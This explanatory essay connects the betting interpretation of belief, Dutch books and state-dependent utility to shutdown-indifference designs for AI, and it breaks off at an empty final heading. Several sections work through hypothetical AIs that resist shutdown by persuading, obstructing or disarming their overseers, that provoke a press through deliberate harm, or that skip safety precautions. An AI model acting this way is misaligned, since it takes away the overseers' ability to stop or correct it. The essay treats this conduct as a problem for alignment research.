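# Using an agent's bets to reveal the beliefs its objective implies

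## What can a bet tell you about an agent's beliefs?

A common way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to offer them a bet on it. A person who will pay 80 pence for a contract worth £1 if it rains tomorrow presumably thinks rain is quite likely. The same reasoning applies to anything that chooses consistently between options, including an AI system. But the inference also depends on what the agent wants, and a mistake about that can lead us to infer the wrong beliefs.

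Suppose an AI has a shutdown button, and its accurate model of the world gives a 90 per cent chance that someone will press the button today. The AI sells a trader a contract for a penny that pays £1 if the button is pressed, although it expects to pay out 90 pence on average. It makes this bad trade because its designers changed its objective so that it has no reason to cause or prevent a press, not because it has been deceived or has miscalculated. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that an agent with one such objective acts, until it learns whether the button has been pressed, exactly as an unmodified agent would if it believed the button would not be pressed. They add that a related proposal by their co-author Stuart Armstrong also leads agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and so to accept bad gambles.

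An observer who saw only the sale would wrongly conclude that the AI thinks a press is almost impossible. We need the ordinary theory of bets to understand the mistake.

### From beliefs to prices and back

Decision theorists describe an agent by two things. One is a probability for each way events might turn out, understood as a degree of belief: 1 for certainty, 0 for what the agent rules out, and the numbers between for everything else. The other is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with the probabilities as weights:

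EU(a) = Σ p(o ; a) × U(a, o)

Here a is the action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and p(o ; a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose for now that the agent wants only money and values every pound equally. It gives rain a probability of 0.8, and someone offers it the £1 rain contract for 70 pence. Buying gains it 30 pence with probability 0.8 and loses it 70 pence with probability 0.2. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70, or 10 pence, so it buys. For a probability q and a price of x pounds, the expected gain from buying is q(1 − x) − (1 − q)x, which simplifies to q − x. The agent therefore wants to buy when the price is below q and sell when it is above q. It is equally willing to do either when the price is exactly q, so q is its fair price for the contract.

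Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, working independently in the 1920s, reversed this reasoning and used the fair price of a bet to find an agent's degree of belief. Philosophers call this the betting interpretation. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2012) define a bet as fair for an agent who would take either side of it, and the agent's degree of belief as the ratio of the bet's price to its prize. Donald Gillies recounts the history in his chapter *The subjective theory*. Ramsey considered measuring beliefs by the feelings that go with them, but rejected the idea because people have hardly any feelings about the things they are surest of. Someone who cuts a slice of bread eats it because they are confident that it will nourish and not poison them, yet they feel nothing in particular. Ramsey therefore looked to action, and he thought betting could reasonably represent action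 in general, since anyone who walks to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run.

People have a reason to name a low price for a bet if they know they will buy it, and a high price if they know they will sell it. De Finetti's scheme, as Gillies describes it, avoids this by having the subject name a price before the experimenter decides who buys and who sells. De Finetti tried this on his students with Italian football results. He also let the porter take part, and the porter, who knew more about football than anyone else there, nearly always did best.

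All this assumes that a pound is worth the same to the agent in every outcome, which is usually untrue of people. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who owns £1, whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and who gives rain a probability of one half. This person should refuse to buy the £1 rain contract for 40 pence. Their expected profit would be 10 pence, but they would lose slightly more utility by falling to 60 pence than they would gain by rising to £1.60. They would buy the contract for up to about 38 pence and sell it only for about 62 pence or more. They therefore have no fair price for a bet of this size, and inferring their belief from the buying price would give a probability about 12 percentage points too low.

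In his early papers, de Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small compared with the person's wealth, which closes the gap between the two prices. Ramsey objected that people cannot be bothered with trifles and preferred stakes in utility. Gillies defends money stakes, arguing that an experimenter can usually find a sum small enough to do no damage but large enough to make the subject think. That seems right for rain and football. But small stakes don't help when the event in the bet changes what money is worth to the agent. If a pound is worth more to someone on wet days than on dry ones, their price for the rain contract will be above their probability for rain even when the prize is a penny. Ramsey's own measurement procedure starts from what he called ethically neutral propositions, roughly those whose truth doesn't in itself affect how good the agent finds the world. Elliott's *Ramsey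 without Ethical Neutrality* later gave a theorem for measuring degrees of belief without such propositions.

Bets can also misrepresent an agent's beliefs when the agent can affect the event. Schwarz gives the example of being confident one morning that he will buy no bets that day. He still shouldn't pay nearly £1 for a contract that pays £1 if he buys none, because buying it would make him lose the bet. For reasons like these, he calls the betting interpretation indefensible as an account of what belief is. Bets can still be used to measure beliefs where the method's conditions hold.

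### Dutch books

Fair prices should follow the rules of probability. No price is negative, a contract on something certain has a price of 1, and when A and B cannot both happen, the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money however events turn out. The Dutch book theorem, as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, says that if a set of prices breaks the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices on which one side is certain to lose.

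The smallest case needs two contracts, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent's fair price for each is 0.6. A trader sells it both for 1.20. Exactly one pays out, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If both prices were 0.4, the trader would instead buy both contracts from the agent for 0.80 and make the same 0.20.

Inconsistent people may well keep their money, since they can decline to bet or may never meet a trader who notices the inconsistency. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, treats a Dutch book as a dramatisation of something already wrong, which is that the agent gives two values to one thing. The rain example fits this account well. Buying "no rain" at 0.6 leaves the agent with the same gains and losses as selling "rain" at 0.4, so this agent values a single contract at both 0.6 and 0.4. The trader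 sells it to the agent at the higher price and buys it back at the lower.

Armendt takes seriously the objection that this picture assumes holding one bet does not change the value of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. A man with four dollars needs two for the bus. He would accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but he refuses to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. He won't pay the sum of the two prices for the pair because money is not worth the same to him in every outcome, not because anything is wrong with his beliefs.

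John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved a converse in 1955: if an agent's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. An agent that values bets by their expected payoff accepts only bets whose expected payoff, by its own probabilities, is zero or more. The expected payoff of several bets together is the sum of their separate expected payoffs, so it is also zero or more, which would be impossible if every outcome were a loss. The proof relies on the number of bets being finite, and a "sure" loss here means a loss in every possible outcome, not just a loss the trader can foresee. For example, an agent that puts less than full probability on a fact the trader already knows will lose for certain on a bet against that fact, even if its prices are consistent.

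Neither theorem is about accuracy. Someone who prices heads at 0.9 and tails at 0.1 on a fair coin is consistent and safe from any Dutch book, but will lose 40 pence on average each time they pay 90 pence for a contract that pays £1 on heads. Whether an AI indifferent to its shutdown button is open to a Dutch book, or only to losses of this ordinary kind, depends on the design.

### Called-off bets and the test for independence

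Bets can also measure how likely an agent thinks one event is, given another. In a called-off bet, two sides bet on the first event but cancel the bet, with a full refund, unless the second event happens. The price the agent considers fair is its conditional probability for the first event given the second. Ramsey remarked that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century.

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5, a late train 0.4, and both together 0.3. The probability of a late train given rain is then 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. So the agent should pay up to 60 pence for a bet that pays £1 if the train is late, but is called off and refunded if the day stays dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a way to build the same bet from ordinary contracts that pay £1 each. The agent buys one contract on "rain and late" for 30 pence and six-tenths of a contract on "no rain"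 for another 30, spending 60 pence in total. If the day stays dry, it gets the 60 pence back. If it rains, it receives £1 if the train is late and nothing otherwise.

Because the pieces add up to the whole, the price of "rain and late" has to equal the called-off price times the price of rain. Gillies proves this with a Dutch book, and his method works with the numbers here. Suppose the agent keeps its prices of 0.6 for the called-off bet and 0.5 for rain, but prices "rain and late" at 0.2. The trader buys that contract from the agent, sells it the called-off bet, and sells it six-tenths of a rain contract for 0.30. The table gives the trader's gains.

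| What happens | "Rain and late", bought at 0.20 | Called-off bet, sold at 0.60 | Six-tenths of "rain", sold at 0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late train | +0.80 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Rain, train on time | −0.20 | +0.60 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| No rain | −0.20 | 0 (refunded) | +0.30 | +0.10 |

Two events are independent when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. In a called-off bet, the condition then doesn't change the price. With ordinary contracts, the price of "A and B" equals the price of A times the price of B, so three prices are enough to tell whether an agent treats two events as independent. The agent that prices rain at 0.5, a late train at 0.4 and both at 0.3 bets as if trains run late more often in the rain, because 0.3 is well above 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

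Failing this test doesn't suggest that an agent is irrational, since most pairs of events in life are correlated. An agent that passes can still have inaccurate beliefs. For example, an agent with prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and a called-off price of 0.4, is consistent, but if trains really do run late more often in the rain, it is wrong to treat the two events as independent. A trader needs to know something about trains to spot that mistake.

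### The shutdown problem

The agents whose bets we consider come from a formal puzzle about switching an AI off. Soares and colleagues give the AI two utility functions: a normal goal, which it should pursue unless someone presses its shutdown button, and a shutdown goal, which it should pursue after a press. The AI acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. The obvious design scores outcomes by the normal goal if there is no press and by the shutdown goal if there is one. But an expected utility maximiser then compares the two cases and tries to bring about the better one. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to it, shutting down is worth 2, and a press has probability one half, so its expected utility is 6. If it could persuade the programmers to lower that probability to one in ten, at the loss of 1 from the value of carrying on, it would do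 so, because its expected utility would rise to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2, or 8.3. If shutting down were worth 20, it would give up some utility to cause a press instead, perhaps by doing deliberate harm so that the programmers press the button. Rescaling the shutdown goal doesn't change how the AI behaves after a press, but it affects whether the AI tries to cause or prevent one. Setting the two values equal doesn't work for long, because a stroke of luck gives the AI more to lose from being off. Researchers are therefore interested in indifference, a change to the objective that removes any reason to cause or prevent the press, usually by compensating the agent for it.

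### Two probabilities for one press

The AI that sold its contract for a penny had an objective of this sort, and two probabilities of a press apply to it. The first is its world model's prediction, 0.9, which is part of the AI's true distribution, p. The second comes from its implied belief, r, which is the belief that fits its choices if we read its modified objective as the original objective plus different beliefs. Here r gives a press zero probability, so the AI would accept any positive price for the contract. The AI need not represent r anywhere internally. For an unmodified agent that values money equally in every outcome, p and r are the same, and a fair price reveals both. Changing the objective can make them differ, because changing what an agent values in some outcomes can affect its choices in the same way as changing the probabilities of those outcomes.

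Ramsey's later view of probability lets us call r a belief even though the AI's own model contradicts it. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript he wrote in 1929, he replaced his earlier psychological reading of degrees of belief with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. A probability in that sense is part of an account of how someone chooses, as r is. But r is a poor guide to whether the button will be pressed. The programmers will press it or not with the probabilities in p, so the trader who paid a penny can expect 90 pence back.

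## Why does changing what an agent values look like changing what it believes?

An expected utility maximiser's choices depend only on each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. If its designers triple the utility of everything in one outcome, that product triples, just as it would if they had tripled the probability instead. Someone watching the agent's choices therefore can't tell which of the two numbers the designers changed.

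### Turning weights into probabilities

Suppose the designers give each outcome o a weight w(o), which is zero or more, and have the agent score its actions by

Score(a) = Σ p(o ; a) × w(o) × U(a, o)

Here p is the true distribution and U is the original utility function. The products p × w need not add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Call their sum N(a), and divide each product by it:

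r(o ; a) = p(o ; a) × w(o) / N(a)

These numbers do add up to 1, and we can rewrite the score as

Score(a) = N(a) × Σ r(o ; a) × U(a, o)

If N is the same positive number for every action, it doesn't affect which action scores highest, so the agent chooses exactly as an unmodified agent that believed r would.

An agent betting on a fair coin wants only money, but values every pound three times as much if the coin lands heads. The products are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for heads and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for tails, so N is 2 and r gives heads a probability of 0.75. We can check this against the agent's bets. Buying a £1 heads contract for x pounds changes its score by 1.5(1 − x) − 0.5x, or 1.5 − 2x, which is zero when x is 0.75. The contract's fair price is therefore 75 pence, although the agent's world model predicts an average payout of 50 pence.

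In this example, the condition on N holds if the agent can't influence the coin, whatever else it can influence. Suppose instead that the agent has £10 and can pay £3 to make the coin land heads for certain. Leaving the coin alone scores 1.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 20. Paying scores 3 × 7, or 21, so the agent pays. An unmodified agent that thought heads had a probability of 0.75 would not pay, because it doesn't care how the coin lands. Paying lowers the modified agent's expected utility under r from 10 to 7, but raises N from 2 to 3. The modified agent pays because heads is weighted more heavily, and no mistaken belief about the coin would give it that reason.

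Weights also can't raise the probability of an outcome to which p assigns zero probability, since zero times any weight is zero. Designers can use weights to make an agent ignore a possibility, but not to make it prepare for one that its world model excludes.

### Effective disbelief

A weight of zero makes the agent ignore an outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call the result effective disbelief, meaning that the agent behaves as if some event could never happen. They compare two agents betting on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The other is unsure how the coin will land, but its reward is fixed if the coin lands heads. It will also bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

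Suppose the second agent's world model gives heads a probability of 0.9, and a trader offers the agent a contract that costs 99 pence and pays £1 if the coin lands tails. The agent's utility is the constant c on heads and the money it makes, in pounds, on tails. Refusing the contract has an expected utility of 0.9c, while buying it has an expected utility of 0.9c + 0.1 × 0.01. The agent therefore buys the contract, even though doing so loses it 89 pence on average.

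Their Theorem 13 extends this to an agent that acts many times. A complete history h is everything the agent observes and does from start to finish, and a policy π is a rule for choosing its actions. R(h) is its original reward for that history. For an event Z, let I(h) be 1 if Z happens in h and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem is that an agent which maximises R while acting as if Z were impossible behaves the same way as an agent which keeps its accurate world model and maximises

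R′(h) = c × I(h) + (1 − I(h)) × R(h)

provided that Z is an unriggable event, one whose probability the agent can't change by its choice of policy.

The proof compares how the two agents value a policy. Let z be the probability of Z given what has happened so far, and let S(π) be the expected reward from histories without Z:

S(π) = Σ p(h ; π) × (1 − I(h)) × R(h)

An agent that disbelieves in Z deletes the histories in which Z happens and scales up the others so that their probabilities add up to 1. Its value for the policy is S(π) / (1 − z). The agent with the constant reward has the value cz + S(π). Multiplying the first value by 1 − z and adding cz gives the second. Since Z is unriggable, z is the same for every policy, so these steps use fixed numbers and both agents rank the policies in the same order.

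Dividing by 1 − z is only valid if Z might still not happen. Once the coin has landed heads, all policies are equally good to the agent with the constant reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how designers might use this. A robot at a concert venue is meant to give wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink, and it later serves at the bar. Half the customers are old enough, and the robot judges this correctly two times in three. It loses a point each time it asks for ID and each time a human check finds it made a mistake with a wristband, but humans check only 1 per cent of customers. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. The robot's best policy is to give everybody a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 points per customer, against about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough.

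The designers can fix this by choosing Z to be "no human checks this customer" and setting the reward to zero whenever Z happens. The robot then acts as if humans check everyone, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. This works because the robot has no influence over whom the humans check.

### When the agent can influence the event

If the agent can affect Z, then z depends on the policy, and the constant c matters. Suppose the coin is fair, c is 12, and the agent expects £10 if the coin lands tails. Leaving the coin alone is worth 11 and making it land heads is worth 12, so the agent will pay to do that. If c is 2, leaving the coin alone is worth 6, and the agent would give up £1 to guarantee tails, which leaves it with 9. An agent that believed heads was impossible would do neither. Setting c to 10 removes both motives, but only until the amount the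 agent expects from tails changes, so the shutdown designs in the next section use compensation that changes with that amount.

Decision theorists use the term "moral hazard" for betting on something you can influence. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of an archer who bets that he will miss, since he can miss on purpose.

The agent's own world model determines whether an event is unriggable for this purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that this model is accurate, and say that if it isn't, designers should apply the methods to the model the agent uses. An agent that wrongly thinks it can influence a coin flip will still waste money trying.

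### How weights can hide a correlation

Weights can also change which events an agent seems to think are related. Two events X and Y are independent under r if r(x, y) is a number that depends only on x times a number that depends only on y. Since r is proportional to w × p, this happens when

w(x, y) is proportional to f(x) × g(y) / p(x, y)

for some f and g. Dividing by p(x, y) cancels the correlation that is really there.

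In the previous section's example, rain had a probability of 0.5, a late train 0.4 and both together 0.3. The weights below keep the probabilities of rain and of a late train the same, but make the two events independent.

| Outcome | True probability (p) | Weight (w) | Implied belief (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late train | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.2 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.2 | 3/2 | 0.3 |
| No rain, late train | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
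| No rain, train on time | 0.4 | 3/4 | 0.3 |

An agent with these weights pays 40 pence for a bet that the train will be late, with the bet called off if the day stays dry. In its world model, the chance of a late train on a wet day is 60 per cent. The agent bets as if lateness were independent of rain, even though it knows that rain delays trains.

Most weights don't do this. If the agent values money three times as much on wet days, its price for rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but its called-off price for a late train given rain stays at 0.6, because tripling the weight of both wet outcomes leaves their ratio unchanged. The same is true of any weights of the form f(x) × g(y), which change how likely each event seems but not how strongly the two are connected. In p, the odds of a late train are six times higher on wet days than on dry ones, and only weights that cancel this factor of six exactly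 will make the events independent. Designers who choose weights without regard to p are unlikely to cancel it by chance, but they will do so systematically if they fix the weight each case should have in the agent's decision, whatever its real probability, as counterfactual weighting does.

Even well-chosen weights can't always make rain and late trains independent. If trains never ran late on dry days, r would have to give "no rain, late train" a probability of zero. Rain and late trains could then be independent only if r also gave dry days or late trains a probability of zero.

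### Savage and the sick wife

Decision theorists encountered this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a representation theorem for agents whose preferences meet a list of conditions. Each such agent maximises expected utility with exactly one probability distribution and one utility function, apart from the choice of scale. This uniqueness holds only if we assume that a prize has the same utility whichever way events turn out. Without that assumption, we can't work out an agent's beliefs from its choices alone.

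The economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty with Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971. In Baccelli's retelling, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and we want to infer from his bets how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Suppose he gives it an even chance, but would value money half as much if she died. He then bets as if success had a probability of two thirds. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he bets as if the operation were certain to succeed, just as Armstrong and O'Rourke's agent bets on tails. Economists call utility that depends on the outcome in this way state-dependent utility.

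A change in what Mr Smith values looks like a change in his beliefs only if it multiplies the utility of every prize in a given outcome by the same number, and that number isn't negative. In one of Baccelli's versions, he would become more cautious if the operation failed and his wife died. His utility for money would be the amount itself if she lived, but its square root if she died. Suppose he can bet on the operation failing, which has a probability of one half, or on an event of probability one tenth that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100, he prefers the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on failure, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. No single probability distribution fits both choices if we assume that his utility for money is the same whether she lives or dies. Nor does one fit if her death would make money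 a burden to him, because he would then rather bet on something impossible than on the operation failing.

Savage replied that we had described the prizes badly, because Mr Smith is choosing between outcomes like "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than between sums of money. Baccelli objects that the theorem then requires preferences about impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Describing prizes this way also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that a person's health affects what money is worth to them.

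The difficulty remains even for an agent that meets all of Savage's conditions. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, starts from an identity that is the reweighting argument in reverse:

Σ p × u = Σ q × (p/q) × u

If q gives every outcome some probability, an agent with beliefs p and utility function u makes exactly the same choices as one with beliefs q and utility function (p/q) × u. We could even say that all of Savage's agents share one set of beliefs and differ only in what they want. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in 1990, and Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls state-independent utility a tacit convention that the axioms don't imply.

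Baccelli adds that we can't even infer from an agent's choices which outcomes it considers possible. An outcome never affects a choice if it has zero probability or if the agent values everything that could happen in it equally. This doesn't conflict with the rule that weights can't give positive probability to an outcome p excludes. An observer can always say that the agent considers an outcome possible even though it never affects a choice, but only by adding that the agent doesn't care what happens in it.

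### Prices in financial markets

Market prices imply beliefs that nobody designed. An extra pound is usually worth more to investors in a recession, when they have less money. Suppose a recession has a probability of 0.2, and an extra pound is worth twice as much in a recession as it is otherwise. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of a pound gives 0.4 for a recession and 0.8 for no recession. A contract that pays £1 in a recession should therefore cost 0.4 / 1.2, or about 33 pence if we ignore interest, even though it pays out 20 pence on average.

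Economists call this one third a risk-neutral probability, because an investor who valued every pound equally would have to believe it to think the price was fair. The buyers pay extra because the money arrives when they need it most, as people do when they insure a house, and not because they overestimate the chance of a recession. Someone who read the price as a forecast would therefore think a recession much more likely than the buyers do.

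For many purposes, we don't need to separate the probability from the value of money. Baccelli notes that some decision theorists work only with the products of the two, which are enough to predict much of the behaviour that economists study. But Mrs Smith needs the probability itself to decide whether to have the operation.

### Is an implied belief really a belief?

If choices determine only the products of probability and value, an implied belief may be just one way to describe those products. It also depends on what we take the original objective to be. An agent that values money three times as much after heads has an implied probability of 0.75 if we compare it with an agent that values all pounds equally. The same bets imply 0.6 if we compare it with an agent that already valued money twice as much after heads, and we can't tell from the bets alone which number to use.

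Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, gives a good reason not to use the word "belief" for what an agent's bets imply. Our degrees of confidence explain much besides our choices. A friend is sad because she doubts she will get a job, an athlete performs badly because he expects to fail, and patients improve because they are confident that a pill works. Christensen thinks that even a being with no preferences could represent some things as more likely than others. On this view, the AI's belief about its shutdown button is the prediction in its world model, which it uses to anticipate observations and learn from them. It does not use the implied belief for either purpose.

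The philosopher Patrick Maher holds the opposite view, which Christensen quotes and rejects. For Maher, probabilities and utilities are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences", and the right ones are those that make the best sense of the preferences. On that view, as on Ramsey's later one, r counts as a belief because it explains the agent's choices, including those it makes after learning something new. Suppose a witness who is right four times in five reports that the fair coin landed heads. The agent's world model moves from 0.5 to 0.8. Weighting heads by three then gives an implied belief of 2.4 / 2.6, or about 0.92. Someone who had really started at 0.75 and heard the same witness would also end up at 0.92, and the two would agree after any other such report.

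The choice of original objective is also less arbitrary for an AI than for Mr Smith. The designers began with one utility function and then modified it, so r measures the effect of the modification. Once we fix that starting point, r is as much a fact about the agent as its prices are, and two people who disagree about r can settle the matter by offering the agent bets. But Christensen still seems right about belief when an agent has a separate world model, because an r that only tracks p at a fixed offset plays no part in the agent's predictions. For someone who doesn't know the original objective, a price of 75 pence for heads is equally good evidence that the agent has been modified and that it is wrong about the coin.

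## What does an agent made indifferent to its shutdown button bet on?

An AI can usually influence whether people press its shutdown button, by persuading them, frightening them or getting in their way. A constant reward therefore won't make the AI indifferent to whether they press it, and its designers need to vary the compensation with what the AI does.

### Armstrong's explosives

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motivations we don't fully know, and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign that it has turned against us. Explosives give little protection against a very capable AI, because it can first take control of them or of the person. But if the AI were indifferent to being blown up, it would probably leave the explosives alone, since taking control of them would add steps to its plan and make the plan more likely to fail.

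Armstrong's method uses a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, which decides whether the detonator works. X is almost certain to be 1, which sets off the explosives. If X is 0, the detonator fails. We sort the possible worlds into groups, so that all the worlds in a group have the same history up to the moment of X. Within a group, U1 is the AI's average utility in the worlds where X is 1, and U0 is its average where X is 0. The new utility function v is the same as the old one, u, in worlds where X is 0. Where X is 1, it is

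v = u − U1 + U0

Subtracting U1 brings the average utility for these worlds to zero, and adding U0 makes it equal to the average for the worlds where the detonator fails. The AI then expects the same utility from both outcomes, so until X happens it doesn't care how likely each one is.

Suppose seizing power is worth 30 to the AI if it survives and 0 if the explosives destroy it, and the detonator works 99 times in 100. Disarming the explosives first would lower its utility by 3. Under its old utility function, seizing power is worth 0.3 on average without disarming them and 27 after disarming them, so the AI disarms them. Under the new one, being blown up is worth 0 − 0 + 30. The AI now gets 30 if it leaves the explosives armed and still only 27 if it disarms them, so it leaves them armed, and the person can almost always destroy it.

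A commenter on Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* noted that this AI acts as if X were certain to be 0, and Armstrong agreed. The commenter asked whether designers could get the same effect by changing the AI's probabilities. Armstrong thought this would be less safe, because the AI would really believe something false and might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs. If it survived an event it had considered impossible, it would also have to make sense of that. In this report's terms, Armstrong wanted to change the implied belief r and leave the true distribution p alone.

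The commenter also doubted that the explosives would help much, because the AI would still have to account for every other way people could stop it, and would appear cooperative until it could defeat all those countermeasures. Armstrong conceded that the difference might be small, but hoped that the AI would deal with the other countermeasures first, giving people some time.

Armstrong also explained in that discussion that the AI values a reward promised for X = 0 in full, even in worlds where X turns out to be 1, and places no value on a reward promised for X = 1. The AI's fair price for a contract that pays £1 if the detonator fails is therefore £1, although the contract pays out a penny on average.

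Sorting worlds by their history prevents a trick that another commenter suggested, in which the AI buys a lottery ticket and arranges to be killed if it loses, so that it survives only as a winner. By the time X happens, the ticket has already lost, so the AI gets the average utility of worlds where the ticket lost and the detonator failed.

The method works only if X = 0 remains possible. If the AI worked out that the detonator couldn't fail, U0 would be an average over no worlds, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. This is one reason Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement, whose probability stays the same whatever the AI learns.

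### Compensation for the press itself

Soares and colleagues used a variation on this method that makes the AI indifferent to the press itself, instead of to a random event that follows it. Let a be the AI's first action, which it takes before anyone can press the button. Its utility is the normal goal, U_N, if there is no press, and the shutdown goal plus a correction, U_S + f(a), if there is one, where

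f(a) = E[U_N | no press ; a] − E[U_S | press ; a]

The first term, a bonus that makes up for being shut down, is what the AI expects from its normal goal in cases where the button isn't pressed, given that it took action a. The second term is what the AI expects from its shutdown goal in cases where the button is pressed, and subtracting it removes any reason to cause a press. The correction doesn't depend on the second action, so after a press it is a fixed amount and the AI pursues its shutdown goal.

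Theorem 4 in the paper concerns the first action. If there is no press, the AI's expected utility is E[U_N | no press ; a] by definition. If there is a press, it is

E[U_S | press ; a] + f(a) = E[U_N | no press ; a]

because the two shutdown terms cancel. The AI expects the same amount in both cases, so the probability of a press makes no difference to the total. The theorem follows: the AI always prefers the first action with the higher value of E[U_N | no press ; a]. Theorem 5, the result about implied belief mentioned earlier, follows at once, because an agent that had only the normal goal and believed that nobody would press the button would rank its first actions in the same way.

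We can check this on the earlier example, in which carrying on was worth 10, shutting down was worth 2, and persuading the programmers not to press the button would lose the AI 1. If the AI leaves the programmers alone, f is 8 and it gets 10 whether or not they press the button. If it persuades them, f is 7 and it gets 9 either way, so it leaves them alone.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares the AI to a gambler who divides $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss decides which box the gambler gets, but the casino first adjusts the amount in the blue box to match the red one. The gambler should put all the money in the red box, as if certain to get that box.

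Unlike a constant reward, the correction f(a) works even when the AI can influence the press, because it resets the reward for each action to whatever the AI would expect without a press. The implied probability of an observation o that doesn't include a press is

r(o ; a) = p(o ; a) / p(no press ; a)

and the implied probability of any observation that includes a press is zero.

This is why the AI in the opening example sold its contract for a penny. It keeps the penny if nobody presses the button, and f compensates it for the payout if somebody does. It will also pay almost £1 for a contract that pays £1 if nobody presses the button. The AI doesn't care about the price of a bet that is called off unless somebody presses the button, because r gives a press zero probability.

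Some of the agent's bad bets are decisions to skip a precaution. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that is writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. With a little extra effort, it could make the machines stop safely after someone presses the shutdown button. That effort brings a benefit only if the button is pressed, so it amounts to a bet on a press, and the AI won't make it. By their Theorem 6, this holds however small the effort is, and however bad unsafe machines are according to the shutdown goal. If the machines make being shut down worse for the AI, f rises by the same amount.

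### The coin and the arm

Theorem 4 shows that the AI won't give up anything just to make a press more or less likely. But it will give something up to change which outcomes come with a press. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss that is worth 10 under the normal goal if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The AI can watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. For simplicity, suppose that nobody else will press the button.

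| First action | What happens | True probability (p) | Implied belief (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Heads, no press | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Watch | Tails, no press | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Build the arm | Heads, no press | 0.5 | 1 |
| Build the arm | Tails, press | 0.5 | 0 |

Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5. If the AI builds the arm, the coin lands heads whenever the button isn't pressed, so building it is worth 10. The AI therefore builds the arm, and would still do so if building it reduced that value by any amount less than 5.

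The AI's world model still predicts, correctly, that the coin will land tails half the time and that the arm will then press the button. But the compensation for a press is based on the cases where the button isn't pressed, and the coin now lands heads in all of those. So the AI gets as much from tails and a press as from heads. The formula for r shows this too, because it divides by the probability of no press, and the AI can choose which outcomes that probability includes.

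Conversely, if an arm already pressed the button on heads, the AI would want to remove it, because with the arm in place every case without a press would be tails. Soares and colleagues worry about a more harmful case, in which an AI expects people to shut it down after something it regards as very good news. It would have a reason to change those people so that they no longer reacted that way. And an AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button for it.

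They call this managing the news, a phrase that the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory. An agent that follows this theory ranks its actions by how well it would expect things to go if it learned that it had taken them. It may therefore choose an action because taking it would be good news, even if the action wouldn't cause anything good.

*Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) gives an example. An agent will lose $150 million on its investments if there is a scandal at a certain company. It thinks the chance of a scandal is 0.4 per cent. A researcher who can find out whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent's behaviour very reliably, plans to send it an e-mail asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the e-mail only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The e-mail explains all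 this. The agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying can't prevent a scandal and its expected loss from one was only $600,000 before the e-mail arrived.

The AI with the arm makes a similar choice for a different reason. Its probabilities p(o ; a) can describe only what each action causes, and it can know that the arm doesn't affect the coin. It builds the arm because f(a) contains an average over the cases without a press. A better decision theory wouldn't change that if the designers kept the same f. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, which would mean asking what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than what happens in the cases where nobody does.

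### The infinite improbability drive

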